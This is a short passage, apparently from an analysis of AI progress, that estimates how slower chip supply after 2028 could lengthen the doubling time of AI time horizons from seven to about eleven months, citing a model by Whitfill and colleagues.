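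A slowdown in chip supply would further test how much AI progress depends on compute. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute can no longer grow faster than the world total after 2028, its growth could drop from threefold to twofold a year. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, that would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to about 11. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months for several years, software would be making up for the missing hardware.
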